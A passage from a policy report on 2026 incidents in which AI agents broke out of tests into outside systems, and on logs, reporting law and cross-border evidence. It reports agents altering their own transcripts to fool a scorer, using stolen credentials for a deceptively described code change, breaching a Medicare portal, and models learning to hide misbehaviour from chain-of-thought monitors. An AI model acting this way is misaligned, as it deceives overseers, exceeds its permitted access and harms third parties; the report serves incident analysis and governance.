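The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96, because METR's search missed some cases its staff knew about. METR saw no agent succeed in changing or deleting earlier entries in its transcript, but could not rule this out. It argues that if some agents had learned to tamper without leaving a trace, it would expect to have also seen attempts of intermediate skill, and it saw none. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, particularly since agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after the period METR examined.

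The agents themselves had trouble with false records. On 13 July, one accidentally posted on the message board under another's name, which set off an unintended reaction. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents, and found one agent that seemed to act on a signature without checking it. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) sees a single pattern in which agents made claims checkable when they had to rely on one another, and some tried to corrupt checks that relied on records they controlled.

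A rogue agent's signature shows at most that the same agent wrote two messages. The victim's records are a better safeguard, because falsifying its own transcript does not remove an agent's commands from the victim's server. In the Hugging Face case, the victim reconstructed much of the attack on its own. Country B should therefore copy the hospital's logs before it reads the company's, then compare the two.

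### Reading 70,000 messages

The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. At one minute each, a person would need about 1,170 hours to read them all, or 29 working weeks of 40 hours. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

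METR's team had six days at OpenAI, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents looked for patterns and picked out short passages for people to inspect. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. METR says it could not have done the investigation in that time without the agents, but it has several doubts about the results.

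The first is plain error. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

METR also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second agent to review the episode, and its review stated that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

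Sol's analysis also called for caution because Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR could not rule out that Sol lied in its analysis, or that reading the transcripts made it more inclined to side with the agents in them. METR noticed no specific lie but was not confident that it would have caught one. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the full transcripts are not public.

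Investigators can reduce these risks by using a model with no part in the incident and by hiding known items in the data to see how many the model finds. They should also have people read the original text behind any finding that could affect a decision about retaliation. Country B's case involves only one agent, but its investigators would still need a model's help if the agent's transcript ran to a million tokens, because nobody could read that much before morning.

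### Reasoning text as evidence of motive

A chain of thought can look like a confession or proof of innocence because it describes goals and plans in ordinary sentences. How far investigators can rely on it depends on two properties. It is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer or action, and *monitorable* if someone reading it can tell when the model is misbehaving. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being a full account of the model's reasons.

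Tests of faithfulness have produced poor results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model that used a hint mentioned it in its chain of thought. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old and the questions were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent in a hospital network. But the study shows that a chain of thought can appear complete while leaving out the real reason for an answer.

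The evidence on whether models' reasoning can be monitored is more encouraging. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI test in which an agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software checks. They also report that models could learn to hide their misbehaviour when developers penalised them for such thoughts. Many of the July agents discussed openly and in detail how to fool the scorer. METR is not sure why they seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read their reasoning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought.

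OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has deployed since the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement about its own system after it knew what to look for.

These findings suggest that investigators should give an admission in the model's reasoning more weight than the absence of one. If the hospital agent wrote "this looks like a real hospital, but I will continue", that would be fairly good evidence that the relevant information had appeared in the run before the agent continued. Country B could conclude very little from the absence of such a sentence.

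Even a faithful chain of thought is evidence only about the agent's reasoning, which may not reflect the intentions of the people who launched it. Anthropic reported that in the 2025 espionage campaign the attackers had told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company. A model working from this false premise would produce innocent-looking reasoning throughout a state attack. Country B should therefore give more weight to the instructions, who wrote them and what the operators did with the stolen data.

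### Running the model again

Investigators could test country A's story by giving the same model the same task and seeing whether it breaks into a hospital again, but the result may be hard to interpret. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different text. Even with this randomness turned off, small differences in how the computers do their arithmetic can change a word, and one different word early in a long run can lead the agent to take different actions.

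If, for example, the agent has a 99% chance of making the same choice as before at each step, the chance that it repeats a whole run is about 37% for 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and below 1% for 500. The surroundings will also have changed. The hospital will have replaced the leaked password, websites will have new content, and any other agents that sent messages during the original run will be gone.

Investigators can still learn something by repeating the test many times in a sealed copy of the network. If the agent tries to leave the network in several of 200 runs, country A's account becomes more plausible. If it never does, the account may still be true, because an agent that misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of not misbehaving in any of the 200. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale even rare behaviour is likely to appear in at least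 one of them.

Sometimes the model is no longer available, as with the research model that OpenAI locked away after the July attack. The decision made sense for safety, but it removed one way to check the company's account. Keeping a model in sealed storage allows a supervised test later, provided the company also keeps the settings, the tools and the exact version.

### How long the records last

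Agents at OpenAI had reached the internet by 26 May, and the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, 55 days later. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, investigators would have lost the records of those first escapes. Whether such records survive depends partly on the law, which still has gaps.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow events to be recorded automatically over their lifetime. High-risk systems include AI used in sensitive fields such as recruitment, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Zhao notes that this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive fields and from 2 August 2028 for the products. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *HANSARD* describes this period as short, because intruders can stay hidden in a network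 for a long time and lawsuits take even longer.

The hospital run would probably fall outside these rules even if country A were in the EU. The Act does not cover tests of a system before it goes on the market or into use, except tests in real-world conditions, and nobody planned the hospital run as one.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering such cases because it is addressed to the developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The documentation includes the chain of events, the model's part in them and a root-cause analysis. This helps once a company has recognised an incident, but it does not ensure that the company still has the raw logs of a run that nobody thought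 important at the time. China's 2023 rules on synthetic media also require providers to preserve records, but in connection with illegal or harmful content.

However, privacy law and commercial contracts often discourage companies from keeping logs. Data protection rules generally tell companies not to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and the log of the hospital run could contain patients' records, because a tool's results become part of the transcript. Some model vendors also offer zero-retention contracts, under which they do not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after the model has answered. A hospital might well insist on such a contract to protect its secrets. But if a customer's agent attacks someone, a vendor with this kind of contract has no text to hand over, and the customer, now a suspect, may hold the only full record.

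A decision not to keep logs is hard to reverse later, because a court can stop a company from deleting text but cannot recover text that was never stored. In May 2025 the US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright claim against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and said that the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts.

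*HANSARD* suggests a compromise in which companies keep hashes of their logs for years, publish summary hashes as they go, and disclose the logs themselves only under legal process. The hashes take up little space and reveal almost nothing about the content. But they are useful only if a copy of the log survives somewhere, because a hash alone can confirm only that a record once existed.

Companies could deal with part of the problem by keeping some details after they delete the text. The time of each tool call, the address it went to and the customer account behind it would help country B learn whose system it was and whether the run had stopped, without exposing any patient's file. Contracts could also require companies to suspend deletion as soon as a security alert or government request identifies an account. Until such terms are common, country B should send its request to preserve logs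 in the first hours, to every company that may hold a copy.

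## What companies hold, disclose and can switch off

Country B can ask companies to stop the agent as well as preserve their logs. The company that knows most about a run is not always the one that can stop it fastest, so country B needs to know what each party controls.

### Who can stop an agent

An agent needs a model to choose each step and a machine to carry it out, and the two are often in different companies' data centres. Cutting off either one stops the agent from taking new steps. The table shows what each party knows and can do in an incident like the one at the hospital.

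| Party | What it knows at first hand | What it can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model; the text of runs it hosts | Revoke a customer's access, end runs it hosts, withdraw the model | See or repair the victim's network |
| Deployer | The agent's task, tools and permissions | Stop the run, cancel the passwords and keys it gave the agent | Remove what the agent left on other systems |
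| Infrastructure provider | The customer's identity, the machines, the traffic | Isolate a server, copy its disk, suspend the account | Tell what the agent was supposed to do |
| Outside tester | How the model behaved in earlier tests | Advise on what the agent may do next, check the company's account | Stop anything |
| Victim | The effects on its own systems | Change passwords, disconnect servers, copy disks | Keep the agent away from other victims |

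The company in country A could end the hospital run within minutes, but nobody there knows about it yet. Until somebody does, the provider in country C has the best chance of stopping it, because it can isolate a server with only an address and a time, without knowing that AI is involved.

If the company in country A rented its model from a developer, the developer would have a harder time finding the right account. It might be serving millions of sessions, so it would need the time of the log-in and some exact text from the commands. It could then revoke the account's access, and the agent would stop at its next step. Withdrawing the whole model would also stop the agent, but every other customer would lose the model too, possibly including other hospitals.

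None of this stops ordinary programs that the agent has already started. If the agent launched a file-deleting script on the hospital's server, the script will keep running after the model is cut off, and only the hospital can stop it.

### How a quick stop destroys evidence

Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the agent's latest instructions and the passwords it was using. Shutting down a rented cloud server often deletes its temporary disks as well. Developers also commonly run test agents in disposable workspaces that the software deletes when a run ends. An engineer who ends the hospital run without first copying this data could therefore erase much of the evidence that it was an accident.

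On a rented virtual machine, the better command is usually to suspend it, which freezes the agent and saves the memory to disk. Engineers can't suspend a physical server in the same way, so they have to take more steps:

1. Block the server's network traffic but leave the power on.
2. Copy the memory and then the disk, and record a hash of each copy.
3. Shut the server down.

The order matters because copying takes time. At 100 megabytes a second, copying 64 gigabytes of memory takes about 11 minutes, during which an agent that is still online could do a lot of damage.

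The hospital has less choice because patients depend on its servers. If disconnecting the records system would endanger someone, or if a script is deleting files, its technicians should do whatever protects patients, even if evidence is lost. That loss matters less if the provider in country C has already preserved the evidence it holds.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Researchers normally use the portal for aggregated data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

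OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It turned to the Medicare portal between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

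Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it when the Hugging Face intrusion led the company to review old runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI first told the government at 2.42 am on 10 September, 84 days after 18 June (83 by the Australian calendar). It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

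The agency's staff opened the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September, after a weekend, they confirmed the weakness was real, rated its impact as low and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. They took the portal offline at 6 pm that day, five days after the warning and nearly three months after the break-in.

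By 18 September an adviser to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, was worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. The agency's head of information security said he would ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. The next day, the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about the breach, along with the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

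Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the institute's, appeared to be "entirely normal". That may be true of the data the agent obtained, but the tabled documents show that it also tried to get non-public data from the institute.

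A Senate inquiry asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman did not attend a separate parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who began with an apology, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

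On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents with fixed deadlines, and another is to explore legal protection for companies that report. A third is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese also promised a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that these are still proposals, with no start date or thresholds for which companies or models they would cover. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

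OpenAI is unlikely to face penalties for the June breach. The Australian Federal Police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics.

### Why an ally heard so late

News of the breach took 93 days from 18 June to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 55 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government.

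The United States and Australia are close allies and share intelligence, but that could help only if the US government knew. According to Information Age's account of the tabled documents, the first warning came from OpenAI. Personal contact with the company did not help either. HeadTopics reports that Marles met Altman in early September, about a week before the email.

Kwon gave two reasons for OpenAI's silence after August. The company wanted to understand more of the facts first, and its staff saw the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both are normal for security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software. They write to the security address and keep quiet until the owner has fixed it. OpenAI's email followed much the same form, describing a "security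 vulnerability", but the company was also reporting that its own agent had broken into a foreign government's server. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected even when it had only partial information.

If OpenAI had been required by law to give notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have been notified about 26 days sooner, but only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks before discovery. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Australia was responsible for the nine-day delay inside its own government, and a published contact point with someone on duty might have removed most of it.

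### Other incidents in 2026

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. The table's dates for Anthropic come from the Anadolu Agency's report on the company's 30 July announcement. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April.

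| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | Disclosure | Delay from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July to the victim, 21 July to the public | 9 and 10 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September to the government, 24 September to the public | 84 and 98 days |
| OpenAI: New South Wales | About the end of September | Unknown | To the state government within 48 hours | 2 days or less |
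| OpenAI: dormant German wiki | Spring | Unknown | Early September, after a Reuters report | Several months |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | "Months" |
| Moonshot AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | "Months" |

Google does not appear in the table. Its executives attended the Sydney hearing, but KBC mentions no Google incident. Google's absence is only weak evidence that it had no incidents, because the table can include only those that somebody made public.

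OpenAI was quickest to disclose in two cases where it had outside pressure or working monitoring. Hugging Face had announced its own break-in five days before OpenAI did, and OpenAI was monitoring its tests in real time by the time of the New South Wales hack. In the wiki case, however, OpenAI officials knew that agents had taken over the site but chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

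On 16 September, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published a timetable for voluntary disclosure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no time limit for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party. The hospital case would therefore probably have no deadline, even though country B would need an answer more urgently than readers of a routine report would.

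### Reporting duties and deadlines

California, New York and Illinois each require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which their laws define identically. The EU and China take different approaches. The table gives the main deadlines.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
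| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |
| China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents | Network incident graded relatively serious or worse | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators |

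The EU Act itself only tells developers to report "without undue delay". The precise deadlines come from the code, which companies sign voluntarily.

China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they mainly bind whoever runs the affected network. A Chinese hospital would have to report that its records system had failed, but a foreign developer of the agent that caused the failure might not have to report anything. Chinese regulators have also begun to impose requirements directly on developers. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Cyberspace Administration recently required them to control models' behaviour, make models traceable and guard against loss of control.

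Reporting deadlines for developers usually run from when the company learns of the incident. If the EU's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. California's 15-day limit would have given the company until 27 August, but the report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the Australian government. Outside the EU, whose members share a regulator for these models, none of these laws clearly requires a company to warn the government of the country where the harm occurred.

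### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report that about 700 of its agents had attacked another company. Arnold and Llerena (2026) reach this view in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI written soon after OpenAI's announcement. They start from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the intrusion caused no such harm.

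The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if three conditions hold at once:

- The model used deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the second condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They are less sure about the first, because the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions but nobody outside the company knew in July whether they had tried to hide it. The third condition looks hardest to meet, since the financial damage was limited, nobody was hurt, and most improvements in a model's abilities arguably raise the risk a little.

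METR's findings in August strengthened the case that the first condition was met. Dozens of agents had altered records of their own runs to fool OpenAI's automated scorer, and this could count as deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could argue that the scorer graded the tasks and was not a safety control. The third condition is still in doubt, so the new evidence doesn't change the conclusion. The Medicare breach fits the definition even less well, because the agent got past a foreign server's restrictions and there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI.

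The definition also requires a company to judge too early whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophe has become more likely. It must decide both before it knows if it has to report, though an investigation is supposed to settle them. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security. They would also cover models used only inside a company, because these are often more capable than its public models and may run with fewer safeguards. The Medicare breach, which became public two months later, also involved an internal agent. A report today has to contain little more than the date and a short summary, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to ask for more.

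### What governments cannot pass on

A US-China incident channel would depend on the same reports. Lee and Hedlin argue that both governments should address company reporting first, because AI companies do not currently give either government the information a useful notice would contain.

In the United States, two federal bills that could help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines. A presidential "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways for companies to report intrusions and other incidents, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

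China's government has much more power over its companies, but its oversight separates authority from expertise, as the staffing of the channel does. Many of the people with the most technical experience work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its records. Lee and Hedlin want Beijing to combine that expertise with authority. They want Washington to make testing mandatory and have independent bodies choose and pay the auditors.

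The Medicare case supports their argument, since Australia could not have warned anyone about a breach that only OpenAI knew of. The Hugging Face case is a partial exception. The victim detected the attack and made it public before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so a government could have passed on a warning without any report from the developer, but it could not have said whose system was responsible. A government that relies on victims' reports will also miss quieter intrusions like the Medicare one, in which the agent did not interrupt the service.

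### Reasons for silence and disclosure

A company that admits a breach gives potential plaintiffs and prosecutors a starting point for a case. It may also lose customers, and a detailed report can reveal what an unreleased model can do. Some delays are legitimate, because early findings can be wrong and engineers may be busy stopping the damage. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

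Companies also have good reasons to disclose. If the victim finds the intrusion or an employee talks to a journalist, the company has to explain both the breach and its silence. A company that speaks first can present its own evidence that the breach was an accident. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, according to Information Age, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search old runs for more. That search suggests OpenAI cares about more than avoiding embarrassment.

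Some invented figures illustrate how rules could affect a company's decision to report a breach. Suppose reporting costs the company $10 million, it would lose $40 million if someone exposed a cover-up, and the chance of exposure is 10%. The expected cost of silence is then $4 million, so silence looks cheaper. The table compares three changes to the rules.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
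|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | 10% × $40 million = $4 million |
| Fine of $20 million for the breach itself | $30 million | 10% × $60 million = $6 million |
| Fine of $100 million for hiding a breach | $10 million | 10% × $140 million = $14 million |
| Legal protection that lowers the cost of reporting | $3 million | $4 million |

A fine for the breach alone makes silence more attractive, because a company is certain to pay if it reports the breach and probably won't if it hides it. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence could discourage reporting in this way unless the government also protects prompt reports or punishes concealment. The review recommended exploring such protection, but Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of its planned rules did not address it. Conscience and concern for long-term trust can also lead a company to report, and may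 be why OpenAI wrote to Australia about a breach that Australia might never have found.

### Mandatory and protected voluntary reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify. A common rule would help an honest company because its competitors would have to disclose their breaches too. It would also settle arguments like the one over the German wiki, where OpenAI decided for itself what counted as an incident.

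However, mandatory reports can contain little detail. A company that fears punishment will have lawyers write the shortest text that satisfies the law, and it may avoid internal tests that could reveal something reportable. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for risk assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Companies tend to report more near misses, and to be franker, when reporting is voluntary and legally protected, but they still choose what to leave out.

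Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, while American pilots can confidentially report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA and in most cases avoid a penalty. A similar split would suit AI incidents. Companies would have to report promptly whenever an AI agent enters someone else's system without permission, and near misses inside a laboratory could go to a protected voluntary scheme.

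Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a short notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with the repair. They also think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have longer deadlines. Longer deadlines are reasonable for a report to a regulator, but not for the warning to the victim. The weakness in the Medicare portal stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach, and anyone else could have exploited it in that time. A first notice needs only the time, the affected system and a contact who will answer questions, and OpenAI had at least that much by 12 August.

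### When anyone can run the model

Most of these measures depend on a company hosting the model, and an open-weight model may not have such a company. The developer does not receive the prompts or outputs when other people run the model on their own machines, and it cannot revoke their access or recall downloaded copies. Taking the model off a website prevents only new downloads from that site.

If the company in country A had used an open-weight model, little would change for country B. The developer could not help, but the company would still have the instructions and logs, and either it or the cloud provider could still stop the run.

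The case is much harder if a criminal runs the model on computers in a private building. The criminal holds the only logs and has good reason to delete them. The criminal's internet provider may be able to cut the connection, but it knows nothing about the model. Investigators have only the hospital's records, network traffic and whatever they can seize. A reporting law for developers achieves little because its deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, which may never happen.

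Nobody can withdraw open weights after release, so developers and governments have to act beforehand. Lee and Hedlin point to an early framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI that sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models in full. They would release yellow-zone models in stages, limit access to approved researchers, or keep the models on their own servers while they assess the weights. They would hold back red-zone models until a review. Such a system depends on good tests, and even a model that passes them can cause an outage if someone gives it a password to a hospital's systems.

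If investigators know which version of an open-weight model was involved, they can run it themselves without the developer's permission. Outsiders could not do this with OpenAI's research model after July. But running the model doesn't recover the original instructions, so investigators still need the deployer's records to learn what the person who launched the agent wanted.

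## Why governments struggle to share evidence and act together

Even if every company preserves its logs, country B still has to see them and believe them. It is natural to expect that this would calm the crisis. Country A would send the records of the hospital run, country B would see that a test had gone wrong, and nobody would retaliate. That argument has four premises:

1. Country A can obtain the records.
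2. Country A is willing to release them.
3. Country B can authenticate them, meaning that it can check that they are genuine and that nothing important is missing.
4. All this happens before country B has to decide how to respond.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice they affect one another. For example, the details that country A cuts from a log to protect its secrets are often the ones country B needs to authenticate the log, and every check takes time.

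### Records in another country

Country B's police cannot order the company in country A or the provider in country C to hand anything over. They usually rely on mutual legal assistance, a treaty procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. A prosecutor in country B writes a request, and the justice ministry sends it to its counterpart abroad. Lawyers there check it against their own law and ask a court for an order. The data then goes back through the same channels. In 2013, a review group set up by President Barack Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil such requests. The figure is old, but even one month would be far too slow for the hospital.

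Mutual legal assistance also normally requires a criminal case, and an engineer who misconfigures a test may not have committed a crime. After the Medicare breach, the Australian police opened no investigation, so prosecutors had no case on which to base a request.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 gives some governments a faster way to get evidence. It lets American authorities demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, wherever the company stores it. It also allows agreements under which another country's authorities can send orders directly to American providers, and Britain and Australia have such agreements. These orders must concern serious crime and may not target US citizens, companies incorporated in the United States or anyone located there. Australia could use its agreement to get the messages of an Australian criminal who had misused an American service, but probably not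 to get OpenAI's records of OpenAI's own agent, because the target would be an American company.

Since 18 August 2026, the European Union's e-evidence rules have let judges and prosecutors in one member state send an order for data directly to a service provider's representative in another, even if the data is outside the EU. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. Authorities can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare a fuller request. If the hospital were in the EU and a judge issued an emergency order at 05:00, a cloud provider covered by the rules would have to hand over the data by 13:00.

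These rules also apply only to criminal proceedings. They cover communications, data storage and similar services, so they fit the provider in country C much better than a laboratory testing its own agent. A provider can also object that an order conflicts with the law of a non-EU country, in which case a court has to review it.

Chinese law restricts sharing evidence with foreign governments. A 2018 law forbids anyone in China to give evidence for a foreign criminal case without official approval, and the Data Security Law of 2021 applies the same rule to any data stored in China that a foreign court or police force requests. A Chinese laboratory that sent its logs to the FBI to prove its innocence could therefore break Chinese law. The United States and China have a mutual legal assistance agreement, in force since 2001, but either government can refuse a request it thinks would harm its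 sovereignty or security. Outsiders may also find it harder to test Chinese models themselves. According to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, regulators have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to limit transfers of training data and model weights abroad.

These obstacles matter much less when the company wants to cooperate. The company in country A owns the log of its test and could give it to its government within an hour, without a treaty request. Beijing could approve a release quickly if it wanted to clear a Chinese company. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for an accident that the company admits, but weak when the run belonged to a customer who refuses to help.

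### What a log gives away

A government that has the log may still decide to keep it. A full log can reveal:

- *capabilities*, because it shows step by step how a model that rivals have never seen solves a problem
- *vulnerabilities*, because the record of a successful break-in also explains how to repeat it
- *customers*, whose names, instructions and files may appear in the text
- *intelligence sources*, if the system had access to secret material.

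*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a near miss in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air to support an armed boarding. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that the military nearly seized the ship before officials found out that AI had generated the claim.

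The account comes from unnamed sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon had made no official statement when Hindustan Times published its article. If American troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have needed to show Beijing the chatbot's log to prove an honest mistake. The log would have included some of the signals intelligence the chatbot had used, and Beijing could have worked out from it which communications the Americans were intercepting. Without the log, Washington would have had to ask Beijing to take its word that a chatbot had misread a cargo list.

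Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, points out that this happened under direct human supervision, and complains that runaway AI gets far more attention than incidents like this one. Because a person asked the questions and sent the report, investigators would need the analyst's account and the military's internal messages as well as the model log, and those are also secret.

Country A can often avoid the secrecy problem by releasing only part of a log. For the hospital run, it could send the instructions, the addresses the agent contacted, the main commands and the time the run ended. These might fill a few pages and would reveal little about how the model works. A partial log would not have helped with the ship, because the secret material helped cause the chatbot's mistake.

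### The copying dispute between the United States and China

Model outputs are a particularly sensitive subject between Washington and Beijing. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of copying US models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also alleged that the companies had hidden their location behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and had tried to extract the models' chains of thought as well as their answers.

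The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called the distillation accusation "groundless". China has also begun to argue that a ban on distillation would itself be an unfair trading practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. This argument is separate from the denial because it concerns whether such copying is wrong, not whether it happened.

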